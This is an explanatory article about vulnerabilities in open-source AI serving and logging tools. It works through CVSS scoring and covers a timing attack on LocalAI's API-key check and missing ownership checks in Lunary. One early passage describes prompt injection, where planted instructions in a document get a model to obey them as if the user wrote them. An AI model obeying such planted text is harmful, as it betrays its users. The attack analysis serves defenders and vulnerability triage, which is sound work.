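# Security flaws in open-source AI application software, and what bug-bounty reports show about them

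## The software, and how a software flaw is named and scored

In October 2024 the security company Protect AI published a list of 34 vulnerabilities in open-source AI tools. The findings came from its own research and from huntr, the platform where it paid outside researchers for such reports. The top entries included a flaw in LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a user's own hardware, and two in Lunary, which records the exchanges between people and models. The Hacker News' *Open-Source AI and ML Models* (2024) named both tools, and SC Media's *AI bug bounty program yields 34 flaws in open-source tools* also covered the list.

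Both tools are AI application frameworks, not models. A framework of this kind is software that serves a model, routes requests to it, records its use or builds applications on it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's security rules should prevent. Most of the vulnerabilities that researchers report in these frameworks are programming errors that web developers have known about for decades, such as a missing permission check or a file name that the program accepts without enough checking. These errors matter here because the software handles sensitive data, such as private conversations and the keys to paid AI services.

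### One chat request, from browser to model

LiteLLM's set-up guide *Lunary* explains how to connect the two tools. In one example, someone asks a maths tutor bot how to solve 8x + 7 = −23. Suppose a school runs that bot on its own servers.

The student types the question into a web page. ChuanhuChatGPT provides such a page, a graphical interface for ChatGPT and other models, with stored chat histories and file uploads. The interface sends the question over the network to an endpoint, an address at which a server accepts one kind of request. It includes an API key with the question, a secret string that shows the program may use the service.

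In this deployment the endpoint belongs to a gateway, LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Getting Started* says it gives applications a single way to call more than 100 models. Real Python's *LiteLLM* describes how the gateway issues "virtual" keys to teams or projects, tracks their spending against budgets, limits how often they may call and retries failed calls elsewhere. The school's real keys for OpenAI or Anthropic stay in the gateway, and the tutor bot holds only a virtual one. This protects the real keys from mistakes in an application, but puts them all in one place.

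If the gateway picks a commercial provider, the question is sent outside the organisation. Otherwise it goes to a model server such as LocalAI. According to the LocalAI documentation, a small core accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's service, so programs written for OpenAI work with it unchanged. The core passes each request to a separate process built around an inference engine. One such engine, vLLM, loads the model's weights into the graphics processors' memory and computes answers piece by piece for many users at once. Many organisations also run vLLM directly as their model server, without LocalAI.

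The weights come from model files. LocalAI can install a model from its own gallery, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a container registry or a configuration file at a web address. A model server therefore routinely opens files that strangers made.

When the answer comes back, the gateway sends a copy of the exchange to a logging tool. In the guide, this takes two lines of configuration, one for successful calls and one for failed calls. Lunary then lets the developers debug those calls, follow whole conversations with users' feedback, and store and revise the bot's prompt templates. MLflow can receive the same logs, according to the reference page *LiteLLM*, though data scientists know it mainly as a tool for recording training runs and storing successive versions of their models.

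Langflow is a visual editor in which a developer joins boxes (a prompt, a model, a document search, a piece of Python code) into a flow. Langflow then runs the flow as an application. The tutor bot could be a Langflow flow, sitting between the web page and the gateway.

Real deployments don't separate the steps above so clearly. LocalAI includes a web interface and a platform for AI agents, and LiteLLM has a web page for administrators. One installation may cover three of the steps, in which case a single flaw may expose all three.

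Authentication establishes who is sending a request, usually with a password or an API key. Authorization determines what that sender may do. Software can do the first correctly and omit the second. For example, a server might recognise Ana's key and then give her Ben's conversations without checking whether she may see them. According to its documentation, LocalAI offers administrators two options. A simple API key gives anyone who holds it full administrator access, with no separate roles, while a multi-user mode distinguishes administrators from ordinary users. The quickstart command enables neither, and according to the documentation, people who expose the server remotely should add protection themselves.

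### Flaws in the software and attacks on the model

Some attacks on AI systems do not depend on a programming error. An adversarial input is crafted to make the model itself go wrong, such as a photograph with a few pixels altered so that an image classifier mislabels it. In a related attack, prompt injection, a document or web page contains instructions that the model follows as though its user had written them. The weakness lies in what the model learned in training rather than in any single line of code, so developers can reduce it, but no patch removes it.

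A software flaw is in code that a person can read, and developers usually fix it with a small change and a new release. This is why Protect AI could include a version to upgrade to with each entry in its list.

A software flaw and manipulation of a model can both be involved when a program treats the model's output as safe. One ChuanhuChatGPT entry on the October 2024 list concerned model output that could run as a script in the reader's browser, because the interface did not make the text harmless before displaying it. An attacker might well have to manipulate the model into producing such text, but the error was in the interface, and a new version of the interface fixed it.

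### Who writes a vulnerability record

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, such as CVE-2024-7010, and a public record, so that researchers, maintainers and the people who run the software know they are talking about the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers and write the records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) allow software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers and bug-bounty providers to become CNAs, and huntr became one.

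The rules require a record to name at least one product that is or may be affected, state the type of flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source. They recommend taking the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a numbered catalogue of kinds of error. CWE-94, for example, covers programs that let outsiders control what code gets generated or run. A CVE number identifies one instance of such an error in one place. The rules do not require a severity score.

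Several of the rules affect what can be concluded from a CVE number. A CNA should give separate numbers to flaws that developers can fix independently and a single number where it is unsure, so the count of records for a product depends partly on judgment. If a CNA cannot clearly decide whether to assign a number, it should lean towards assigning one. Anyone who disagrees may dispute the record, which can then carry a "disputed" tag. A number therefore means that a CNA found the evidence reasonable, though the maintainers may disagree. Under the rules, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but a well-documented risky setting that an authorized user switched on should not. This distinction can be hard to make for tools whose purpose includes running their users' code. A CNA may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, so AI software gets no special treatment.

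A LocalAI flaw from 2024, CVE-2024-6983, shows how the work is divided. The copy of its record at GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, lists huntr as the CNA. According to the entry, version 2.17.1 let an attacker upload a binary file and have the server execute it, an error classed as CWE-94. About two hours after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment that demonstration code existed, that an attacker could not readily automate the attack, and that success would give total control of the software. CISA adds such assessments to new and recent CVE records, in a separate section of each record. It may also fill in a missing CWE number or severity score there, but CISA's *Vulnrichment* states that the agency will never overwrite what the CNA wrote.

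The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists every CVE record. NIST's analysts used to try to add product lists and their own severity score to every record, even where the CNA had already supplied a score. NIST dropped that goal on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although the analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, they could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. NIST now gives priority to certain groups of records, and The Hacker News (2026) lists first the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. NIST no longer routinely adds a second score where a CNA has given one, though anyone can request one by email. A flaw in an AI tool outside the priority groups will therefore often have only the score that the CNA chose.

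### The severity score

That score normally comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned and maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. An analyst makes eight judgments about a flaw, and a formula turns them into a number from 0 to 10. The formula described here is from version 3.1. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports that version 3.0, which the LocalAI record uses, has an identical formula.

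Seven of the judgments have numerical weights:

| Letters | What the analyst judges | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | From where the attacker can reach the flaw | Network 0.85; Adjacent (same local network) 0.62; Local (on the machine) 0.55; Physical 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack works at will or needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; Low (a user's account) 0.62; High (an administrator's) 0.27 |
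| UI, user interaction | Whether another person must do something, such as open a link | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| C, confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker can read | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| I, integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| A, availability | How much the attacker can put out of action | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

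The eighth, S for scope, records whether the harm stays within the part of the system that contains the flaw or crosses a security boundary into another. For unchanged scope, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* define the score in three steps:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

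A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. Scores always round up, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. When the scope changes, a different impact equation applies, the sum is multiplied by 1.08 before the cap, and the weights for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50.

The score is published with a string of abbreviations, called the vector, that records the judgments behind it. AV:N, for example, means that the attack vector is Network. For the LocalAI flaw, the vector in OSV's *CVE-2024-6983* (2024) has Network as the attack vector, Low for both complexity and privileges, None for user interaction, an unchanged scope, and High for all three kinds of harm. This means the attacker works over the network, needs an ordinary account but no special preparation or help from a victim, and can read, alter and stop everything within the vulnerable program's reach. Impact is 6.42 × (1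 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44), or 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 2.84. The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. CVSS rates scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or above as Critical, so this flaw is High.

Changing one letter can move a flaw into another severity band. The LocalAI flaw would score 9.8 (Critical) if the attacker needed no account, and 7.2 if the attacker needed an administrator's account. The score therefore depends heavily on how the analyst interprets "privileges required" for a tool that lets anybody sign up, since an attacker can get an ordinary account with almost no effort.

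The formula also gives quite different harms the same score. A flaw that anyone on the network can exploit without an account scores 7.5 if it exposes all the data and does nothing else, and also if it only crashes the service, because C and A have the same weights. High attack complexity would lower either score to 5.9. On Protect AI's October 2024 list, a flaw that let attackers read files through ChuanhuChatGPT and another that let them tie it up with a slow text search both score 7.5. A school would probably not consider a leak of its pupils' conversations and an afternoon without the tutor bot equally bad.

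Nobody has published a reason for the formula's particular constants. According to Mell and colleagues, members of the CVSS group at FIRST sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by expert opinion, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the sorting. The fit was imperfect. To measure the error, Mell and colleagues had 12 of the group's experts compare 66 vectors, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. They merged the answers into a ranking by a voting procedure and measured how far the official scores lay from the nearest scoring that agreed with it. The average gap was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. The equation therefore expresses its maintainers' opinion quite faithfully, though a difference of a tenth or two between two flaws means very little. They did not test whether that opinion tracks the damage that attacks do.

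### Severity and the chance of attack

A CVSS base score measures how severe a flaw is and does not estimate how likely anyone is to attack it. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* explains that version 3.1 added this warning to the specification but introduced no new metrics. The base score also does not account for where the software runs. A copy of LocalAI on a laptop with no outside connections and a copy on the open internet both get 8.8 for the same flaw. CVSS has optional "temporal" adjustments for changes over time and "environmental" adjustments for local conditions. The people who run a system have to work out the environmental adjustments themselves.

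The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. A group of practitioners, researchers and officials that formed at FIRST in early 2020 developed it, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). Its machine-learning model uses about 1,400 signals, including databases of attack code and reports of attackers' activity, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version for June 2026, covering more than 318,000 CVE records. On a test of how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, the new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514, where guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security, which generates the public scores and sells support for them, points out that fixing every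 vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would mean fixing over half of all published vulnerabilities, and that attackers use only a small fraction of those.

EPSS forecasts attacks, while CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV) lists flaws that have already been attacked. US federal civilian agencies must fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, as do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing demonstration code do not count. An entry is therefore good evidence that someone has really tried to exploit a flaw. The lack of an entry is much weaker evidence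 that nobody has, especially for a specialised AI tool, because CISA can list a flaw only after it finds an attack or someone else notices and reports one.

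## Timing attacks on API keys: the LocalAI case

CVE-2024-7010, the LocalAI flaw listed first in Protect AI's October 2024 list, is in the code that checks API keys. In version 2.17.1, that code accepted correct keys and rejected wrong ones, but it could take slightly longer to reject some wrong keys than others. An attacker could in principle use these differences to work out the correct key. This is a timing attack, which infers a secret from how long a program takes to respond. Success would be worth some effort, since a simple LocalAI key gives its holder full administrator access.

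LocalAI compared the submitted API key with the stored one using ==, the ordinary equality operator in Go, the language LocalAI is written in. *Information Exposure* (2024), an entry in the security company Snyk's database, traces the flaw to this operator and credits a researcher called mvlttt with finding it. The official record, MITRE's *Timing Attack in mudler/localai* (2024), has a misleading description, written by huntr, about cryptographic algorithms and passwords.

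### One character at a time

The simplest way to compare two strings is to check them character by character and stop at the first difference. If the stored key begins with k7Q, a guess that begins with "a" fails at the first character, while a guess that begins with "k" gets one character further, so the refusal comes back slightly later. The attacker tries every possible first character, keeps the one with the slowest refusal, and moves on to the second position.

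A key of 32 characters drawn from 62 symbols (uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits) has 62³² possible values, or about 2.3 × 10⁵⁷. If an attacker can confirm each character separately, finding the key takes at most 62 × 32 = 1,984 guesses, which a script could send in seconds.

Protect AI wrote that an attacker can use the LocalAI flaw to infer the key "one character at a time". This would require Go to compare strings one character at a time, and the resulting differences in response time to be large enough to measure from outside the server. Neither Protect AI's list nor the CVE record provides measurements for either condition.

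### What noise does to the attack

An attacker can measure only the total time between sending a request and receiving the reply. Besides the key comparison, that total includes network travel, queueing, and other work on the server. These other delays vary from one request to the next by far more than the comparison takes.

Averaging many measurements reduces the noise, but slowly. Call the typical error of a single measurement σ. The average of n measurements then has a typical error of σ/√n. To compare two guesses, the attacker subtracts one average from the other, and the difference has a typical error of σ√(2/n). The real time difference, δ, has to exceed that error by some safety factor z:

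δ ≥ z × σ × √(2/n), and therefore n ≥ 2 × (zσ/δ)²

Suppose one more matching character adds 1 nanosecond, or three or four clock cycles on a modern processor, and the noise is 50,000 nanoseconds. With z = 3, the attacker would put two guesses in the wrong order about once in 740 comparisons. The attacker would then need n = 2 × (3 × 50,000 / 1)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁰ measurements for each guess. At 1,000 requests a second, one guess would take about 520 days and all 1,984 would take about 2,800 years.

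The formula squares the ratio of noise to signal, so a quieter connection greatly reduces the number of measurements an attacker needs. If the noise were only 1 microsecond, as it might be between two machines in the same rack, each guess would need 18 million measurements. At 10,000 requests a second, that would take half an hour per guess and 41 days for the whole key. The attack would no longer be absurd, though an administrator would probably notice six weeks of continuous failed logins.

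The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that errors are independent and cancel out, but a real server's speed changes over hours with its load, and extra measurements do not remove that kind of error. However, attackers can do better than a plain average by filtering out slow replies to reduce the noise. Most network delays add time, so the fastest replies carry the most information.

Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009) designed filters of this sort in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* and measured the smallest timing difference they could detect. It was between 15 and 100 microseconds across the internet and as low as 100 nanoseconds on a local network.

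For about a decade, those figures suggested that distance was a fair defence against small timing leaks. In *Timeless Timing Attacks*, Van Goethem and colleagues (2020) showed how to avoid much of the network noise. The attacker makes two requests reach the server together, for example by putting them in one packet, so that both have the same delay on the way. The attacker then checks which reply comes back first instead of measuring response times. This let them detect differences of 100 nanoseconds over the internet, about a hundred times smaller than ordinary remote timing could detect.

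Their attack on web servers relied on HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol that carries several requests over one connection at once. According to LocalAI's *CLI Reference*, the current server offers HTTP/2 if the operator turns on its built-in encryption, so the method is at least relevant to such an installation. It would still have to detect a timing difference far below 100 nanoseconds. Because the formula above squares the ratio, detecting a 1-nanosecond difference takes 10,000 times as many measurements as detecting a 100-nanosecond one.

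### How Go compares two strings

Go's developers published a benchmark with a change to the compiler, *cmd/compile*, in which a complete comparison of two equal strings took about 6 nanoseconds. A 32-character key on a slower machine may take a little longer, but the difference between a guess that fails at the first character and one that fails at the last is still only nanoseconds. That is well below what either group of researchers could detect from another machine.

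On most computers, the code also does not compare the key character by character. It first compares the lengths of the two strings, and an official test by Go (2020) checks that the compiler keeps this order. A guess of the wrong length therefore fails before the program looks at any of its characters. An attacker who could measure this step would learn the key's length, but that would help very little, because all the shorter keys together number only about 1.6% as many as the keys of 32 characters.

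If the lengths match, Go compares the contents in blocks. On 64-bit ARM processors, which many phones and some servers use, the main loop compares 16 bytes at a time, equivalent to 16 ordinary letters or digits. In the timings in Go's *internal/bytealg*, the improved routine took 12.5 nanoseconds whether it compared 6, 9 or 15 bytes. Nine extra characters made no measurable difference, even without network delays.

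On the Intel and AMD processors in most servers, Go's routine compares a key of this length in eight-byte blocks. The processor compares all eight bytes in one operation, so a block with seven correct characters fails as fast as a block with none. The attacker therefore sees a change in timing only after guessing a whole block correctly. An eight-character block has 62⁸, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴, possible values, compared with 62 for a single character. A 16-byte block has about 4.8 × 10²⁸.

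Protect AI's account of the attack is therefore wrong for the usual hardware. The comparison stops at the first wrong block, so its timing does leak some information about the key, but an attacker would have to guess a whole block at once to use it, and there are too many possible blocks to try.

The textbook description is accurate for at least one family of processors, the Chinese LoongArch. Go's routine for it, *src/internal/bytealg/equal_loong64.s* (2022), loads one byte from each string, compares them, and stops at the first difference, so only the noise protects the key. Developers have good reason not to rely on the details of the language, because they can't know which processor a login check will run on or how the next version of the compiler will compare strings.

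### Why one flaw scores 7.5 and 5.9

huntr and NIST each scored the flaw, and they agreed on seven of the eight judgments in the CVSS formula. Both had the attacker working over the network, with no account and no help from a victim. Both put the harm to confidentiality at High and the other two harms at None, with scope unchanged. They differed on attack complexity, which huntr called Low and NIST called High.

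The impact part is the same for both, 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Exploitability differs:

huntr: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5 (High)

NIST: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22, and 3.60 + 2.22 = 5.82, which rounds up to 5.9 (Medium)

The formula rounds only once, at the end, so the second sum may look wrong to readers who check it in a public database. Intruder, a security company that displays both vectors, shows NIST's subscores as 3.6 and 2.2, which add up to 5.8.

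NIST's judgment fits the evidence much better, because an attack that may need billions of measurements per guess does not work at will. If anything, 5.9 is still too high, since the "High" rating for attack complexity covers both attacks that take an afternoon to prepare and attacks that would take centuries.

huntr had an opportunity to reconsider. According to the change history in CVEFeed's *Timing Attack in mudler/localai* (2024), huntr first filed the flaw under CWE-200, a broad category for exposed information. NIST analysed the record on 13 November 2024 and chose CWE-203, for differences in behaviour that an outsider can observe. huntr adopted that category the next day, and in October 2025 moved to CWE-208, which is specifically about timing. Its low-complexity score stayed as it was.

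Other databases repeat the disagreement. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-7010* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 5.9. Mend.io's *CVE-2024-7010* (2024), from a company that sells vulnerability scanning, gives 8.7 under version 4 of CVSS, again with low complexity. An organisation that fixes every flaw scored 7.0 or above would treat this one as urgent or leave it for later, depending on which database it reads.

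CISA added to MITRE's copy of the record that demonstration code exists and that an attacker could automate the attack. These facts point towards the more serious reading, but neither shows that the attack succeeds in a reasonable time, because a program that sends guesses and records response times is easy to write and automate even if it never recovers a key. In April 2026, EPSS, which forecasts exploitation, gave the flaw a 0.26% chance of attack within 30 days, according to GCVE. That ranked it about midway among the vulnerabilities EPSS covers.

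Both scores may understate the harm, because they count the loss of the key only as harm to confidentiality. Someone with administrator access to LocalAI can also delete models and change settings. If an analyst rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability all as High, the flaw would score 9.8 with low attack complexity and 8.1 with high. The published scores therefore depend heavily on judgments about how hard the attack is and which of its consequences to count, and the record contains no explanation of either.

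### Constant-time comparison

The standard fix is constant-time comparison, which takes the same time no matter where the strings differ. A longer key may still take longer to compare, but the time must not depend on the key's contents.

The method uses two bitwise operations. XOR gives zero if two bytes are identical and a non-zero number if they differ. OR combines each result into a running record, which can never return to zero once it is non-zero. The program checks every position, even after a mismatch, and accepts the key only if the record is still zero at the end.

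Suppose the stored key is k7Q2. For the guess k7Qx, the first three characters match, so XOR gives 0 for each. Computers store "2" as the number 50 and "x" as 120, and XOR of those two numbers gives 74. The final record is therefore 74, and the program rejects the guess. For the guess a7Q2, the first position gives 10 and the rest give 0, so the record is 10 and the program rejects that guess too. Both rejections take four steps, although one guess is wrong at the start and the other at the end.

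Go's crypto/subtle package has a function for comparing strings in constant time. It returns at once if the two strings have different lengths, so it does not hide the length of the key. Developers can hide the length too by first running both strings through a hash function, which turns any input into a value of fixed length, and comparing the results. A similar leak can arise when a server has several valid keys and stops at the first match, since the response time then depends on the matching key's place in the list. To avoid this, crw-server, an unrelated program written in Rust, checks a submitted key against every valid key. LocalAI's constant-time code stops at the first match, but only someone who already has a valid key could learn anything from that.

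### The repair that is off by default

In LocalAI's code, the fix for the timing attack is an option that is off by default, so updating alone does not enable it. The vulnerability records, however, give the impression that updating is enough. MITRE lists versions before 2.21 as affected, Snyk recommends version 2.21.0 or higher, and Protect AI marked the entry as fixed.

In March 2026, LocalAI's authentication code used Go's constant-time function to compare keys only if the operator had set the option UseSubtleKeyComparison. Otherwise it used ==, the operator that led to the CVE record. LocalAI's start-up options from February 2026 set the default to "false". The developers have since reworked part of the authentication code, but the command-line reference from late November 2026 still gives the same default.

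To enable the fix, operators have to start the server with the flag `--use-subtle-key-comparison` or set the environment variable `LOCALAI_SUBTLE_KEY_COMPARISON` to true. A scanner that only compares version numbers with the CVE record will report any version from 2.21 onwards as safe, even if the operator has done neither.

The history of the fix is a little unclear. In July 2024, a LocalAI contributor proposed moving the key check into its own file (dave-gray101, *refactor*, 2024). The developers closed that proposal and adopted a second version, "auth v2", on 17 September. This is probably the change that the CVE record links to as the fix. However, Protect AI's *Timing Attack Vulnerability in API Key Handling* (2024), a database entry dated 30 September, still described the flaw as unpatched and recommended constant-time comparison. A month later, Protect AI told users in its list to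 upgrade to 2.21.

The LocalAI project says it made the safer comparison optional because the check slows each request somewhat. The delay hardly matters, since comparing all 32 bytes takes some tens of nanoseconds at most, while a language model typically takes a large fraction of a second, or several seconds, to write an answer. The safer setting would therefore be a better default, even though the attack it prevents is impractical on most machines. Under the CVE Program's rules, an insecure default should count as a vulnerability, so if the plain comparison was a vulnerability in version 2.17.1, it seems to still be one now.

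For most installations, other settings deserve attention before timing attacks. A server left with the quickstart settings has no API key. Operators who set a key choose it themselves, and constant-time comparison does not stop an attacker from guessing a short or memorable one. User accounts with personal keys limit the damage if one key is stolen. But according to LocalAI's *Authentication & Authorization*, the old shared keys keep working with administrator rights, so an organisation that moves to accounts should remove them.

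The same authentication code also had a flaw that was much easier to exploit. Until version 4.9, LocalAI protected only paths whose beginnings matched a list, and left all others public. Di Giacinto's *What landed in LocalAI 4.9* lists several unprotected paths, including alternate ones for chatting with a model and for importing one. The global key check did not apply to these paths, so an attacker who knew them could use them without a timing attack.

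## Missing permission checks: Lunary and other multi-user tools

Lunary, the logging tool in the school example, requires users to log in, but in 2024 researchers repeatedly found actions it let logged-in users take without checking that they had permission. One of these flaws, CVE-2024-7473, was on Protect AI's October 2024 list. Protect AI's *IDOR Vulnerability in Prompt Update Function* (2024) describes an attacker who logs in as User A and edits one of User A's prompts. The browser's request to save the edit includes the prompt's identifier. Suppose User A's prompt is number 512 and User B's is number 513. If the attacker changes 512 to 513 before the request is sent, the server overwrites User B's prompt.

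Security researchers call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. A user changes an identifier in a request and gets access to someone else's data. The server needs the identifier to find the right prompt, but it fails to check whether the user is allowed to access that prompt. Hiding User B's prompts from User A's screen doesn't help, because User A controls their own browser and can send the server any request.

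The prompts in this case belonged to Lunary's "Evaluations" function, which developers use to test a bot, so a malicious change would probably have spoiled a test rather than altered what students saw.

### Identity, role and ownership

Before a server carries out a request, it needs to check the sender's identity, their role, and the ownership of the item involved. Authentication covers identity, and authorization has to cover both role and ownership. A role determines what kinds of action the sender may take. A viewer, for example, might be allowed to read prompts but not delete them. An ownership check confirms that the item belongs to the sender, or to a project or organisation they may use. User A has a valid login and a role that allows editing prompts, so only an ownership check would stop the attack.

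Ownership is complicated in Lunary because one server can hold the data of several organisations. An organisation contains projects, and team members have roles such as admin, viewer and prompt editor, according to huntr's *Spotlight on acciobugs*. A teacher might have access to the maths tutor's project but not to a counselling bot's. A second school on the same server should have access to neither.

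### Lunary's flaws, one endpoint after another

Two flaws in version 0.3.0 of Lunary let users tamper with other organisations' projects. CVE-2024-1625 let them delete any project, because the deletion endpoint did not check whether the project belonged to the user's organisation (GCVE, 2024). CVE-2024-1626 let them rename any project, and OpenCVE (2024), another public database, lists much the same cause. Both endpoints received a project identifier and needed the same check. However, Tenable's *CVE-2024-1626* links to a different patch from the one linked for the deletion flaw, so Lunary's developers seem to have fixed the two flaws separately.

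NIST scored the renaming flaw higher (8.1) than the deletion flaw (6.5) because it judged that renaming also exposed confidential information. The renaming flaw's description mentions only a change of name. Most people would rather have a project renamed than deleted, so this order is hard to defend.

Lunary's role checks were also flawed. Up to version 1.2.2, an admin could promote any member of an organisation to owner, and the new owner could delete the organisation's projects, according to MITRE's *CVE-2024-3504*. Version 1.2.7 fixed this.

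CVE-2024-4146 was in the function checkProjectAccess, which ran before the endpoints' own code and decided whether a user could enter a project. The function checked whether the user belonged to the organisation that owned the project but, according to NVD, did not check the table that lists who has access to each project. In the school example, a volunteer invited to the maths project could have opened the counselling project and read, changed or deleted everything in it. Protect AI's *Unauthorized Project Access in API* (2024) lists versions 1.2.13 to 1.2.25 as affected.

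CVE-2024-5714 affected Lunary's endpoints for inviting people and changing their roles. Ileana Barrionuevo, a security engineer, found it by running Lunary on her own machine, watching how it behaved, and then reading the source code. The server took a list of project identifiers from the request and wrote each one into the access table without checking that the projects belonged to the sender's organisation. Someone with permission to manage a team could add their own colleagues to another organisation's projects, or add that organisation's users to their own projects, with roles as high as owner.

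According to Intruder, Lunary's developers had tried to check which organisation a user belonged to, but the code read an attribute called org_id when the real name was orgId. Lunary's server code is in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, where reading an attribute that does not exist gives the value "undefined" instead of an error. The check probably failed because the code read the misspelt name from both the sender's record and the other user's, got "undefined" each time, and let the request through because the two values matched. An ordinary test with two users from the same organisation would not reveal the problem, because the check is supposed to let that request through.

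The October 2024 list included two other serious flaws in Lunary, both in version 1.3.2. CVE-2024-7474 let a user change an identifier in the web address to view or delete "external users", the people who use an application that Lunary monitors, such as the students who talk to the tutor bot. CVE-2024-7475 concerned SAML, a standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another, such as a school's central login system. The SAML settings determine which login system Lunary trusts. Protect AI's *Improper Access Control on SAML Configuration* (2024) explains that an attacker could change these settings without authorization and might then be able to log in as someone else.

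### Why one repair left other endpoints open

A single code change in version 1.3.4 fixed both the external-user flaw and the SAML flaw, as the patch links in GCVE (2024) and CIRCL's *GHSA-286r-8vxx-54v4* (2024) show. The prompt-update flaw affected the same version of Lunary, and the same researcher reported it and the external-user flaw, but a separate change fixed it only in version 1.4.3. An organisation that upgraded to 1.3.4 to remove the two critical flaws would still have had this one.

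Lunary had another SAML flaw, CVE-2024-6582, which let a user from one organisation change the login settings of another. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6582* (2024) lists every version before 1.4.9 as affected. An attacker who knew a victim's email address could use the flaw to take over the victim's account. The harm is similar to that from CVE-2024-7475, but INCIBE lists a score of 4.3 for CVE-2024-6582, while OSV's *CVE-2024-7475* (2024) lists 9.1 for CVE-2024-7475. People who decide what to fix by score alone would probably have left CVE-2024-6582 for later.

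Prompts have the longest history of missing permission checks in Lunary. *CVE-2024-4151* describes how users of version 1.2.2 could view and update prompts in any project through requests for template versions. They could also view any prompt by giving its identifier to an endpoint that did not check who owned it, according to yack.one's *CVE-2024-5131*. Vulners' *CVE-2024-5128 IDOR Vulnerability in lunary-ai/lunary* describes a third flaw, which gave access to prompts stored in datasets. Version 1.2.25 fixed the first two flaws. In version 1.2.13, users could create, change, read and delete variations of prompts in another organisation's datasets, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-5389 Detail*. The October 2024 flaw followed in version 1.3.2. In version 1.6.2, a user could still read another user's prompt data by visiting certain URLs, which version 1.6.3 fixed, according to VulDB's *lunary-ai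 lunary up to 1.6.2 access control*.

The likely reason is that each endpoint looked up its own records, so developers had to remember to add an ownership check to each one. A bounty report normally describes the endpoint that the researcher tried. If the developers add a check only there, every other endpoint with the same omission remains vulnerable. The shared function for project access did not solve this. Checking that User A may enter project 7 does not show that prompt 513 is in project 7, so an endpoint that receives a prompt identifier must also check that the prompt belongs to the project.

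In its advice on the SAML flaw, Protect AI recommended auditing the other critical endpoints for similar problems. The later prompt flaws suggest that the developers either did not fully follow this advice or missed some endpoints.

### Whether the attacker needs an account: 9.1 or 8.1

huntr scored CVE-2024-7474 at 9.1 (Critical) and NIST scored it at 8.1 (High). Both judged that an attacker could read and alter a great deal but not put the service out of action. The impact part of the CVSS formula is therefore the same:

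Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1) = 5.18

They also agreed that the attack works over the network, has low complexity and needs no help from a victim. But huntr set "privileges required" to None, with a weight of 0.85, and NIST set it to Low, with a weight of 0.62:

huntr: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and 5.18 + 3.89 = 9.07, which rounds up to 9.1

NIST: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84, and 5.18 + 2.84 = 8.02, which rounds up to 8.1

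The scores differ only on whether the attacker needs an account, and NIST is right that the attacker does. NVD's *CVE-2024-7474 Detail* (2024) describes "a user" viewing or deleting the records. Protect AI's *IDOR Vulnerability Allowing View/Delete of External Users* (2024) is clearer. Its attacker first logs in to the Lunary dashboard, yet the same entry scores the attack as needing no account.

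CISA at first agreed with huntr, adding a matching score of 9.1 on the day of publication, 29 October 2024, according to CVEFeed's *IDOR in lunary-ai/lunary* (2024). NIST added its own score on 4 November, and CISA withdrew the 9.1 in January 2025. The change history doesn't include a reason, so CISA may simply have been removing a duplicate once NIST had finished.

The same disagreement recurs across the series. huntr gave the project-deletion flaw 7.5 and NIST gave it 6.5, again because only NIST counted the need for an account. For the prompt-update flaw, Protect AI also published 7.5, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7473* (2024) shows 6.5. But NIST was inconsistent. For CVE-2024-4146, both organisations chose None for the privileges required, which gives 9.8, although the attacker in Protect AI's scenario is an organisation member using their own access token. Counting that account would lower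 the score to 8.8.

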